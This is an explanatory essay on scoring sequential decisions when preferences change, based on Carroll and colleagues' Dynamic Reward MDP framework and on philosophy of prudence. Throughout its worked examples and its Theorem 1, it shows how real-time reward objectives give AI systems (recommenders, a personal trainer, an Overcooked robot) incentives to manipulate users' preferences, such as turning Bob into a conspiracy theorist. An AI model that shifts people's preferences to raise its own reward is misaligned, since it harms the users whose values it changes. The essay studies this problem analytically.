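# Scoring decisions by the preferences of the moment or by the whole course of events, when preferences change

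## Sequential decisions when preferences change along the way

In a sequential decision problem, someone takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is taken. Saving for retirement, treating a chronic illness and recommending videos night after night are examples. To compare courses of action, a planner needs a way to score them, and the standard mathematics assumes a single scale of value from beginning to end. But people's tastes and values shift over the years, sometimes over an evening, and often because of the course of action being scored.

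In philosophy, this difficulty belongs to the theory of prudence, which concerns what it is to manage one's own life well. In *Prudence*, Bricker (2014) describes a man who sets himself goals in his youth, attains all of them, and in old age looks back with disgust, convinced that he wasted his youth on vain pursuits. He did well by the standards he had when he acted, but badly by the standards he has at the end. Bricker argues that if prudence is about a life as a whole, there must be some way to settle what the man's concept of the good is overall, not merely what it was at particular times.

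The same thing happens when someone else does the planning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier wishes or her later ones. To state such alternatives exactly, the paper extends a standard model of decision-making, which needs explaining first.

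### One reward function for every step

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has four parts, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is a set of states, where a state describes the situation at one moment and includes everything that affects what can happen next. A is the set of available actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This move from s to s′ is called a transition, and the reward R(s, a, s′) is a number that scores it. For the retirement saver, the state might be her age and bank balance, and the action might be the share of her salary that she saves. T might then reflect the uncertainty of market returns, and R might be the value of what she has left to spend that year.

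A policy, π, is a rule that fixes an action for every state. It differs from a list of acts drawn up in advance, because it covers the year the market crashes as well as the year it doesn't. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the planner optimises, counted from 0 to H − 1. Following a policy for H steps produces a trajectory, the full record of what happened. Chance enters through T, so one policy can produce many trajectories, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

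$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Because policies are scored by the sum of rewards, a step with a poor reward can belong to the best policy if it opens up better steps later. But the reward function R doesn't change over time. Either a saver at thirty and the same person as a pensioner at seventy score a year of thrift in exactly the same way, or R doesn't represent the preferences of either one in particular.

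### A family of reward functions

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is the tuple

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle$$

The new symbol θ is a reward parameterisation, a label for a person's evaluative state, and Θ is the set of all such labels. The paper also uses the term "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) now gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, so an action can change the person as well as her circumstances. A trajectory ξ records both the state of the world and θ over time, and the best action at a given moment can depend on the state, the current θ and how many steps remain.

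Each θ has a reward function that scores every possible transition, including those that occur while the person has a different θ. The same transition can therefore have different scores under two parameterisations θ and θ′, so R_θ(s, a, s′) need not equal R_θ′(s, a, s′).

Bricker's man strives in his youth, and that same stretch of history scores high under the θ of his youth and low under the θ of his old age. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has one member.

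Carroll and colleagues define the reward function R_θ informally. It is what we would get by applying the best available technique for learning a person's values from her ratings or choices now, while her preferences are θ, to learn how she would currently evaluate any transition. The definition is deliberately minimal. Someone who has just eaten and wants no more food has hardly changed her values, and Carroll and colleagues think that changes in appetite or belief should generally not count as changes of reward function. But they expect actual learning techniques to treat all of these alike, so some of what the model records as a change of preference will be a change in appetite or belief. They also assume that the planner knows every R_θ and how actions change θ. This is very unrealistic, but it helps the argument, because if it is still unclear whose preferences should count when the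 planner knows all this, the problem cannot be due to a lack of knowledge.

### When no policy is best from every standpoint

In an ordinary MDP the phrase "optimal policy" needs no qualification. In a DR-MDP it needs a standpoint, the θ from which the scoring takes place. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_{\theta}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

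with the same θ at every step, whatever θ the person happens to have at that step. If some policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, it is the natural choice for the problem as a whole. If no policy is, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous.

A θ is "reachable" if at least one policy gives it a positive probability of occurring at some step. The standpoints that have to agree therefore include any frame of mind that the planner could bring about, even if it never does. They exclude an idealised frame of mind, perfectly informed and perfectly calm, if nobody could ever be in it. Carroll and colleagues leave such standpoints out to keep the analysis simple. Different scores do not by themselves create ambiguity, because two parameterisations can score every policy differently and still have a best policy in common. Scores from different standpoints also need not lie on a common scale,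 because each θ ranks the policies in its own units.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

One toy example from the paper runs through much of what follows. An AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories; picture it as a service that picks his videos. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy videos ("influence") or does nothing. Influence puts him in the state θ_influenced, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing returns him to θ_natural, or keeps him there. He begins in θ_natural. The outside world has only one state, so Bob himself is the only thing that ever changes. His scores are these:

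| Bob's standpoint | System does nothing | System influences |
|---|---:|---:|
| θ_natural | 10 | −100 |
| θ_influenced | −100 | 100 |

Both rows apply at every step, whatever Bob's preferences are by then. Bob as he is now does not want to be shown the videos, even at steps when he would already be a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system to show him the videos at every step, even if he stops being one. Over H steps, the best policy under θ_natural is to do nothing throughout, for a total of 10H, while the best policy under θ_influenced is to influence throughout, for a total of 100H. No policy is best under both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

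The ambiguity depends on the numbers, as Carroll and colleagues concede. They defend the numbers they chose as ones Bob might give if asked, in each frame of mind, to value each possible transition. A man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists may well say that he would hate to see the videos, and would hate it most for a future self who had become a conspiracy theorist.

The paper gives the same four numbers to a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she now favours nudges even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Many people who side with the earlier Bob will side with the later Diana. The two problems have the same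 structure and numbers, so any reason for treating them differently, such as the idea that θ_natural is the real Bob, must come from outside the formal description.

### Influence and the inaction policy

"Influence" is a neutral term here, defined by comparison with the inaction policy, π_noop, which takes the do-nothing action at every step. Under π_noop, the parameterisations of the person's reward function follow a sequence θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}, and Carroll and colleagues call the probability distribution over such sequences the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates incentives for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences that function.

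Influence is measured against what would have happened anyway, which may include changes in preferences. A teenager's preferences change without anybody's help, and a policy that froze them would count as influence just as much as one that sped up the change. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, inaction would return him to θ_natural, so a system that kept him as he was would be influencing him. Influence also doesn't have to be intended. The paper gives the example of an objective that rewards a policy only for being random. If random actions happen to shift the person's preferences, that objective creates incentives for influence under the paper's definition. Earlier work on agents' incentives would generally call the shift an accidental side effect.

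The definition is clear only if it is clear what counts as doing nothing. Bob's example is constructed to make this simple. A real recommender has to show something, and researchers who measure how much algorithms amplify content have used several baselines: a feed in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, another recommender, or no platform at all. The same system could count as influencing its users relative to one baseline but not another. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as doing nothing, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

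A smaller problem is that, taken literally, the definition misses any change the last action makes to θ_H, the person's final frame of mind, because the sequence stops at θ_{H−1}. Some objectives score everything by θ_H, and for these it makes sense to read the sequence as extending one step further to include it.

### Objectives as weights on a grid

In this framework, an objective is a function U(ξ) that assigns a number to each trajectory, and the best policy has the highest expected value of U. In a normatively ambiguous problem, choosing U means choosing the standpoint from which to score each step.

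A grid makes the options visible. Give it one row for each of the H transitions, and one column for each of the H + 1 parameterisations the person goes through, from θ₀ to θ_H. (The extra column is there because the person is in θ_H only after the last transition.) The cell in row t and column k contains the score of transition t from standpoint θₖ. An objective then puts a weight on every cell and adds up:

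$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{k=0}^{H} w_{t,k}\, R_{\theta_k}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Real-time reward puts a weight of 1 on the diagonal, where k = t, and 0 everywhere else, so it scores each step by the preferences held at that step. Initial reward puts its weight on the first column, and final reward puts its weight on the last.

Suppose the system runs for three steps with Bob, and does nothing at first but influences him twice after that. He is in θ_natural for θ₀ and θ₁, and in θ_influenced for θ₂ and θ₃. The grid looks like this, with the diagonal in bold:

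| Transition | θ₀ (natural) | θ₁ (natural) | θ₂ (influenced) | θ₃ (influenced) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0: do nothing | **10** | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 1: influence | −100 | **−100** | 100 | 100 |
| 2: influence | −100 | −100 | **100** | 100 |

The diagonal adds up to 10, the first column to −190 and the last column to 100. The top right cell shows how Bob the conspiracy theorist judges the step at which the system left him alone, which he regards as a loss. If the system had done nothing all three times, Bob would have stayed in θ_natural, every cell would contain 10, and all three objectives would give 30. Final reward therefore ranks the mixed plan above inaction, while initial reward and real-time reward rank it below. At this horizon, though, real-time reward is highest for a plan that influences Bob at every step.

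Other objectives need small additions to this picture. A compromise between standpoints puts weight on several columns. Privileged reward scores everything by one authoritative parameterisation. It may need an extra column, because the person may never have those preferences on the trajectory being scored. Some objectives combine a set of weights with a restriction on which policies the planner may use.

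Real-time reward and what are here called trajectory-level objectives differ in which cells of the grid receive weight. Both are formally functions of the trajectory. Real-time reward takes θₜ from the record at each step, scores that step by it, and sums the scores. Both also allow far-sighted planning. A planner who maximises real-time reward over fifty steps looks fifty steps ahead and takes into account how the person's preferences will have changed by then.

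### Hare's three kinds of preference

Philosophers had named some of these cells well before the formalism. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished three kinds of preference. Now-for-now preferences are those I have now about what happens now. Now-for-then preferences are those I have now about what happens at another time. Then-for-then preferences are those I will have at that other time about what happens then.

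If "now" is step 0, the top left cell of the grid is a now-for-now preference, the other cells in the first column are now-for-then preferences, and the other cells on the diagonal are then-for-then preferences. Initial reward and real-time reward share only the top left cell. Final reward's column lies to the right of the diagonal in every row, so it shares no cell with real-time reward. Its cells are later judgements of earlier steps. From step 0, they would be "then-for-now" preferences, which are not among Hare's three types. From the end of the trajectory, they are now-for-then preferences whose "then" is in the past.

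Hare was committed to something close to the claim that the first column and the diagonal coincide for anyone who can see far enough ahead. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls the relevant principle Conditional Reflection. Under this principle, if I know in full what my preference would be in some imagined situation, I must already have a preference about that situation with the same direction and strength. Hare used it to get from other people's preferences to my own, by having me imagine myself in their place with their desires. Applied to my own future, it would give me a present now-for-then preference matching every then-for-then preference I foresee, so with full foresight, initial reward and real-time reward could never differ.

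Rabinowicz doubts the principle and offers a counterexample. If I were a sadist, I would wish to cause pain. Knowing this does not make me wish now that I should cause pain if I became one, because I regard that preference as corrupted. He concludes that the principle at least needs qualifying, and that it may be better understood as a requirement of rationality for people who are ideally integrated and self-confident than as a conceptual truth. Similarly, Bob in θ_natural can know perfectly well what he would want as a conspiracy theorist and still score it at −100. The two objectives can therefore differ even for someone who foresees everything.

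The notation R_θ(s, a, s′) has no argument for the θ that the person will have during the transition. In the bare model, Bob therefore cannot express that he objects to watching the videos while he has his current preferences, but does not object to a future Bob watching them if that Bob has already come to love them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model can represent preferences about changes in one's own preferences only indirectly, for instance when the state contains enough information to recover θ.

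### Putting θ into the state

One objection to this construction is that the state of an MDP is supposed to contain everything relevant. If it matters whether Bob is a conspiracy theorist, we can include that in an enlarged state, ṡ = (s, θ), and define a single reward function over the enlarged states. There is then only one standard of optimality, and the ambiguity seems to disappear.

Carroll and colleagues reply by writing the reward out in full:

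$$r_t = R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

At the step where the system first influences Bob, θₜ is θ_natural, which scores the step at −100, and θₜ₊₁ is θ_influenced, which scores it at 100. The reward function has to return a single number. The most straightforward candidate is −100, the score from θₜ, but a modeller who follows that rule at every step has adopted real-time reward. The enlarged state did not require this. She chose it when she filled in the numbers, and she gave no reason for passing over θₜ₊₁ and every other column of the grid. If she instead leaves open how the number should depend on the two parameterisations, her model still does not determine what is optimal.

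The objection is partly right. Once someone has settled on an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP with a single reward function, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state. But they must choose the objective first, and the rewriting does not settle which one to choose. An enlarged MDP that contains only the diagonal scores also loses information that the grid preserves. It leaves out how a person who is not being manipulated judges a future in which he is happily manipulated, and Carroll and colleagues single out such judgements as ones that may matter a good deal.

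## Scoring each step by the preferences held at that step

Real-time reward keeps the sum from the ordinary MDP but lets the scorer change along with the person:

$$U_{RT}(\xi) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}, \qquad \text{where each } r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This method adds up the scores on the diagonal of the grid, where each step is scored by the preferences held at that step. Nobody has to decide whether the saver at thirty or the pensioner at seventy is the better judge of her life, because each judges only the years she is living through. The scores are also easy to collect, because a person can rate each moment as it happens, while scores off the diagonal require her to rate a moment that is over or hasn't come yet. Recommender systems trained on live engagement optimise something close to this objective, as a later section describes.

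### The case for the person who lives through the moment

The intuition behind real-time reward, as Carroll and colleagues put it, is that only the current self's evaluation should matter for each moment, because the current self is the one experiencing it. Suppose a woman of twenty-five longs to spend her retirement at sea, but at sixty-five she gets seasick and would rather garden. It is hard to see what good a boat would do her now, however much she once wanted it, since she would not want to be on it.

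Some philosophers of well-being have turned this thought into a theory. They start from the desire theory. In its simplest form, as Heathwood (2015) describes it in *Desire-Fulfilment theory*, getting what they want is good in itself for people, and not getting it is bad in itself for them. Most desire theorists add that satisfying a stronger desire does more good. But people often want something at one time and get it at another, when they no longer want it or don't want it yet. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* raises the question of when, on the desire theory, such a person benefits, if at all.

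Concurrentists answer that she doesn't. On their view, satisfying a desire benefits someone only while she has the desire and its object obtains. The woman on the boat gains nothing from her old longing, because she never has the longing while she is on the boat. In Hare's terms, now-for-now and then-for-then preferences count towards well-being, but now-for-then preferences do not. One version, simple concurrentism, adds that the size of the benefit depends on how strong the desire is when it is fulfilled. This gives one number for each cell on the diagonal, and their sum is real-time reward.

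Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends a stricter version, which also requires the person to be aware that her desire is satisfied. Real-time reward does not require this awareness. R_θ scores what happens, so a planner who knows more than the person does could earn a high score for something she never finds out about.

Concurrentists have two main reasons for leaving out desires that have lapsed. Krister Bykvist, in comments published in 2007 on a paper by Dennis McKerlie, appeals to the autonomy of "person-stages", meaning a person as she is during one stretch of her life. He holds that an earlier stage shouldn't run the affairs of a later one. Heathwood, in an earlier paper on subjective desire satisfactionism, objects that a theory that counts long-gone desires can be as paternalistic as an objective list theory, on which certain things are good for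 people whether they want them or not. Forcing the woman to sail because she used to want to would be paternalistic even though the wish was once her own.

Other desire theorists deny that the overlap is necessary. Dorsey holds that people can benefit from the satisfaction of a future-directed desire, and that they benefit at the time they have the desire. The blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) favours the same answer if benefits must have a date, though its author doubts that they must. It suggests replacing talk about benefit with talk about acting for someone's sake, which makes the view easier to accept. If I finish the boat my friend longed to build when she was young, I might be doing it for the sake of the young woman she was, even if she no longer cares about it.

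Eden Lin has worked out another alternative, asymmetrism, on which the benefit comes at the time of the desire or the time of its object, whichever is later. Suppose I thanked my host last night without any desire to do so, and this morning I very much want to have thanked him. On this view I benefit this morning but did not benefit last night. A concurrentist has to say that I never benefit. Lin claims only that asymmetrism is the best option for a desire theorist who thinks people can benefit when a desire and its object don't overlap in time, and he leaves open whether they can.

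For a planner, this dispute is about whether to give the cells off the diagonal any weight. On Dorsey's view, the sum should include some of Bob's present horror at what he might become, whereas the concurrentists would count that horror only for the step he is in now. The boat example seems to favour the concurrentists, but it is an easy case for them because the woman's preferences changed by themselves.

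Concurrentism is also not enough to justify maximising real-time reward. It is a view about how much good a given life contains at each moment, given the person's desires at that moment. A planner who maximises real-time reward chooses among lives in which the person has different desires, and so partly chooses the desires by which the life is scored. One can accept that Bob the conspiracy theorist benefits from getting his videos and still deny that this is a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To treat the benefit as such a reason, the planner has to add up scores based on different desires as if they were on a common scale. The next section examines that assumption.

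### Bob under real-time reward

Bob starts in θ_natural. If the system does nothing for H steps, he stays there and scores each step at 10, for a total of 10H. If the system influences him at every step, θ_natural scores the first step at −100, but by the next step he is in θ_influenced, which scores every later step at 100. The total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Over a horizon of H steps, constant influence scores 100H − 200 and inaction scores 10H, so constant influence scores higher when H is greater than 200/90, or about 2.2. Inaction scores higher at horizons of one step (10 against −100) and two steps (20 against 0), and constant influence scores higher from three steps onward (100 against 30 at H = 3).

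We can rule out the other plans by working backwards from the end. For each of Bob's two frames of mind, the table shows the highest total still available and the first action towards reaching it.

| Steps left | Bob is in θ_natural | Bob is in θ_influenced |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 10, do nothing | 100, influence |
| 2 | 20, do nothing | 200, influence |
| 3 | 100, influence | 300, influence |
| 4 | 200, influence | 400, influence |

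In the entry for θ_natural with three steps left, doing nothing scores 10 now and leaves Bob in θ_natural with two steps to go, which are worth 20, so the total is 30. Influencing him scores −100 now but puts him in θ_influenced with two steps to go, which are worth 200, so the total is 100. Once Bob is in θ_influenced, the system never gains by letting him return to θ_natural, because the step that does so scores −100.

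Carroll and colleagues write that for any horizon above 2, the optimal policy influences Bob whatever his current state. The table shows a small exception, which is that if Bob is still in θ_natural with one or two steps left, the best action is to leave him alone. A system that follows the optimal policy from the start never reaches that situation.

In these calculations, H is the number of steps until the service ends. H can also be the number of steps a system looks ahead when it replans at every step. In that case, a system that looks two steps ahead never influences Bob, because it faces the same choice between 20 and 0 each time. A system that looks three steps ahead starts influencing him immediately.

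A stronger objection from Bob would only lengthen the horizon needed for the system to choose influence. If influence scored −1,000 under θ_natural instead of −100, the system would leave him alone at horizons of up to 12 steps and influence him from 13. This is because his objection counts once, on the step when he still holds it, while his later approval counts on every step after that. Even this effect depends on a convention. The first step is scored by θ₀, the preferences Bob holds when it begins. If it were scored by θ₁, the preferences he holds when it ends, the system would choose influence even at H = 1.

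Diana has the same numbers as Bob, so under real-time reward her personal trainer starts nudging her at the same horizon.

### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that what happens to Bob happens more generally. Their Theorem 1 concerns finite DR-MDPs of a kind they call 2-reward. These have deterministic transitions and exactly two parameterisations, θ₀, where the person starts, and θ_Δ. The only way to reach θ_Δ is to take a particular influence action in a particular state, s_Δ, which the planner can reach from the starting state. The change is irreversible.

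The remaining condition concerns average reward in the long run. For a policy π that starts from state s and parameterisation θ, define

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{U_{RT}(\text{first } h \text{ steps})}{h}$$

Let s′_Δ be the state that follows the influence action, and let Π₀ be the set of policies that never bring about θ_Δ. The condition is that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

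$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon$$

That is, the changed person can have a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person could have under the best policy that leaves her preferences alone. If all this holds, then real-time reward creates incentives for influence at every sufficiently long horizon, meaning that every optimal policy changes the person.

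The proof constructs a policy that beats every policy in Π₀. It starts with the π that does well after the change. If π chooses some of its actions at random, the proof replaces it with a deterministic policy that does at least as well. The new policy goes from the starting state to s_Δ by the shortest route, takes the influence action, and then follows π forever. The k steps before it starts following π may have very low rewards, but their combined reward is a fixed number, so dividing it by the horizon h gives an amount that shrinks towards zero as h grows. The new policy therefore has the same long-run average from the start as π has after the change, and this average beats that of every policy in Π₀ by more than ε. Over a long enough horizon, its total is ahead by more than εh, which is positive. So no policy that leaves the person's preferences alone can be optimal.

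The averages exist because a fixed policy in a finite deterministic problem eventually repeats a cycle. The last step of the published proof also treats Π₀ as a finite set, so that one horizon is long enough to beat every policy in it. The set of policies that ignore how many steps are left is finite, but the set of policies that depend on that number grows with the horizon. The result still holds, because any path through a finite deterministic problem consists of cycles plus a remainder of limited length. Taking the number of steps left into account can therefore improve a policy's total by at most a fixed amount, which εh eventually exceeds.

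The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob's example fails one of them, since he returns to θ_natural whenever the system does nothing, yet influence is still optimal for H ≥ 3. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with a long-run average of 100 after the change and 10 without it. The theorem would not apply if Bob were miserable as a conspiracy theorist. For example, if θ_influenced scored everything at −100, influence would not be optimal at any horizon.

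The theorem also doesn't imply that the influence is bad. A good music teacher may meet its conditions if the pupil who has learned to love practising is better satisfied, by her own standards, than the pupil who never took it up. The conditions are worrying because they don't restrict how the change comes about or, provided the horizon is long enough, how strongly the person objected to it beforehand.

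In another of the paper's examples, a robot has a mundane reason to influence a person's preferences. The two make soup together in the video game Overcooked, where each soup earns 25 points and takes three deliveries of onions and one delivery of a plate. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player who cares about the score but also has a favourite job. Her reward is the points scored, plus a bonus of θ for every onion she delivers and 1 − θ for every plate. At θ = 0 she enjoys delivering only plates, and at θ = 1 only onions. Doing a job makes her like it more, so every onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and every plate halves it. A player at θ = 0 can get at most 26 from each soup, while a player at θ = 1 can get 28, because a soup needs more onions than plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until the player gives up and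 fetches onions, even though nobody thinks it is better to prefer onions. After three onions, θ has gone from 0 to 7/8.

### What a longer horizon changes

Long horizons can give planners a reason to influence people, but earlier researchers disagreed about whether shortening them would help. Some advised keeping AI systems short-sighted, others gave examples of influence with a horizon of a single step, and a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon removes certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

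A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible without removing the quick ones. For example, if changing someone's opinion takes ten steps, a planner with a horizon of five steps cannot do it.

A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile. Changing someone's preferences takes time that the planner could have spent satisfying her current ones, and the gains may come late. For example, the system can convert Bob in one step, but doing so is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least three steps. Theorem 1 describes this effect in the long run.

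The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon includes later losses that a short one leaves out. The paper's example is a recommender that can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and she gives lower rewards from then on. Suppose a trusting user scores news at n and clickbait at c, with c greater than n, and a disillusioned user scores the best thing on offer at d. Over one step, clickbait is better because c is greater than n. Over two steps, showing clickbait first gives c + d, while showing news first gives n + c, because the recommender can still show clickbait at the end. News first is therefore better when n is greater than d, meaning that a trusting user scores ordinary news higher than a disillusioned user scores even the best thing on offer.

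If n is greater than d and her disillusionment is permanent, the same reasoning keeps the recommender on ordinary news at every step except the last, when there is no future trust left to protect. A recommender that looks two or more steps ahead and makes a new plan each time never reaches a last step, so it shows her news throughout. (Clickbait on a final step counts as influence only if the definition extends to θ_H.)

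These effects can all occur in a single case, and an appendix to the paper works one out in full. The planner makes one choice at the start, either to influence the person at every step or to do nothing throughout. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence takes two steps to work, and the person, who still has her original preferences, scores each of them at −10. After that she has new preferences, which score the next step of influence at 9, the one after at 8, then 7, and so on downwards, like a craze that wears off. For horizons of two steps or more, the total for influence is

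$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11-t) \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$$

and the total for doing nothing is H.

| Horizon H | Influence throughout | Do nothing | Higher total |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | do nothing |
| 4 | −3 | 4 | do nothing |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | do nothing |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | do nothing |

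With a horizon of one step, the planner cannot change the person's preferences. With two to five steps it can, but doing so is not optimal. Influence is optimal from 6 to 15 steps, but not at any longer horizon. A designer who cuts the horizon from 20 to 10 for safety would therefore create the incentive she was trying to remove. Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the rewards after the change keep falling and influence does worse in the long run than leaving the preferences alone.

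The better option can keep changing however long the horizon gets. In another constructed case, influence earns 1 at every step, while the alternative earns a tiny amount on the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is ahead at every odd horizon and behind at every even one. The long-run averages are equal, which shows why the theorem requires a gap strictly greater than zero. Carroll and colleagues regard such cases as contrived. They expect that as the horizon grows, many kinds of influence will go from impossible to possible but unprofitable, and then to optimal. This is a guess about the world that the mathematics doesn't establish.

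Real services also give a recommender more than one way to influence users, and each depends differently on the horizon. A company might lengthen its recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait and find that the system can now plan far enough ahead to make users addicted. If it then shortens the horizon to deal with the addiction, the clickbait comes back.

### Planning one step at a time

The extreme case of a short horizon is myopic reward. At each step the planner chooses the action that maximises the expected value of that step alone:

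$$\max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

The scores come from the same diagonal cells that real-time reward adds together, but the planner never gives up reward in one cell to gain more in another. This rules out the trade-off that led to Bob's conversion. While Bob is in θ_natural, leaving him alone scores 10 and acting to convert him scores −100, so a myopic system leaves him alone however long it runs.

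If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him, doing nothing scores −100 and showing him another video scores 100. The system shows him the video and faces the same choice at the next step. A myopic system would never have made Bob a conspiracy theorist, but it keeps him one. The clickbait recommender is worse, because the action with the highest immediate reward also changes, as a by-product, a user who started out with no complaints. The planner cannot take the harm from that change into account.

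Myopia also causes problems when influence is not a concern. Diana's trainer never gets her off the couch, because the first nudge scores −100 and the later workouts that would make up for it fall outside the trainer's horizon. The same problem arises with anything unpleasant now but useful later, including most medical treatment and much teaching.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time, always the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It does no planning, and its designers may think of it as short-sighted. But how long a session lasts after a given video depends on what the system recommends next. The company deploys the system, records session lengths, retrains the predictor on the new data and redeploys it. In reinforcement learning terms, retraining evaluates the current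 policy, and picking the video with the highest new prediction improves on it. Repeating these two steps is a standard way to find the best long-horizon policy, so if the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the policy a far-sighted planner would choose. Its effective horizon is then the session, or whatever longer period its designers have chosen to measure. Actual systems may fall short of this because accurate predictions are difficult to get, users' circumstances keep changing, and companies filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. How much these factors weaken the effect is still an open question.

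## Adding up rewards from different standpoints

Bob's total under real-time reward is meaningful only if two assumptions hold. The first is intertemporal comparability, which means that a score of 10 from Bob before he takes up conspiracy theories represents the same amount of value as a 10 from him afterwards. The second is additivity, which means that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments. Carroll and colleagues note that real-time reward needs both assumptions, and that philosophers and economists dispute both.

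### A plan that is worse from every standpoint

An appendix to their paper has an example in which comparability does all the work. A person starts with parameterisation θ₀. If the system influences her, she moves to θ_Δ or stays there, and if it does nothing, she returns to θ₀ or stays there. Nothing else in her world changes. Her scores are these:

| Standpoint | System does nothing | System influences |
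|---|---:|---:|
| θ₀ | 5 | 0 |
| θ_Δ | 25 | 20 |

Bob's two frames of mind disagree about the videos, but this person never wants to be influenced. In both frames of mind, she scores doing nothing 5 points above influence, so constant inaction is the best policy from both standpoints and the problem is not normatively ambiguous. Real-time reward still favours influence. Here are four of the eight possible plans for three steps:

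| Plan | Real-time reward | Total from θ₀ | Total from θ_Δ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| nothing, nothing, nothing | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| influence, nothing, nothing | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| influence, influence, nothing | **45** | 5 | 65 |
| influence, influence, influence | 40 | 0 | 60 |

In the third plan, the first step scores 0 under θ₀, and the second and third score 20 and 25 under θ_Δ. The total of 45 is the highest real-time score of any plan, yet the person ranks this plan below constant inaction in both frames of mind. The same pattern holds at every horizon H of two steps or more. The plan with the highest real-time score influences her at every step but the last and totals 20H − 15, while constant inaction totals 5H.

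Carroll and colleagues think the system should leave her alone. All her reward functions agree, and the researchers would respect her autonomy to make the final judgement about whether the higher scores are worth having. They acknowledge that someone could conclude the opposite, that agreement among all of a person's standpoints is not enough to settle how a system should treat her.

### Adding a constant to one row

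Every score in the θ_Δ row is 20 higher than the one above it. Real-time reward therefore equals the total from θ₀ plus a bonus of 20 for each step she spends in θ_Δ. Influencing her subtracts 5 points now and adds the bonus at the next step, so it increases real-time reward at every step except the last.

Suppose the difference between the rows were some other constant, c. Influence would increase the total reward if c were more than 5, but not if it were less. But c doesn't affect what she prefers in either frame of mind, because it adds the same amount to the reward for both of her options in θ_Δ.

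The same test works on any objective. Add a constant c_θ to all the scores from each standpoint θ, and see whether the best plan changes. If one fixed standpoint scores every plan, each plan's total rises by the same amount, H times c_θ, and the ranking stays as it was. (This relies on all plans having the same number of steps.) Real-time reward becomes

$$U'_{RT}(\xi) = U_{RT}(\xi) + \sum_{\theta} c_\theta N_\theta(\xi)$$

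where N_θ(ξ) is the number of steps at which the person has parameterisation θ. The planner can change N_θ by influencing her, so the constants can reverse the ranking.

They can reverse it for Bob too. If we subtract 90 from both of his scores as a conspiracy theorist, doing nothing scores −190 and influence scores 10. He still prefers the videos by 200 points. But influencing him at every step now scores a total of 10H − 110 over H steps, which is less than the 10H from inaction however long the service runs. So the incentive to convert him depended on a constant that does not affect his preferences in either frame of mind.

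Theorem 1 has the same problem because its main condition compares the changed person's long-run average with the unchanged person's. Adding a large enough constant to the changed person's scores will make that condition true, and subtracting a large enough one will make it false.

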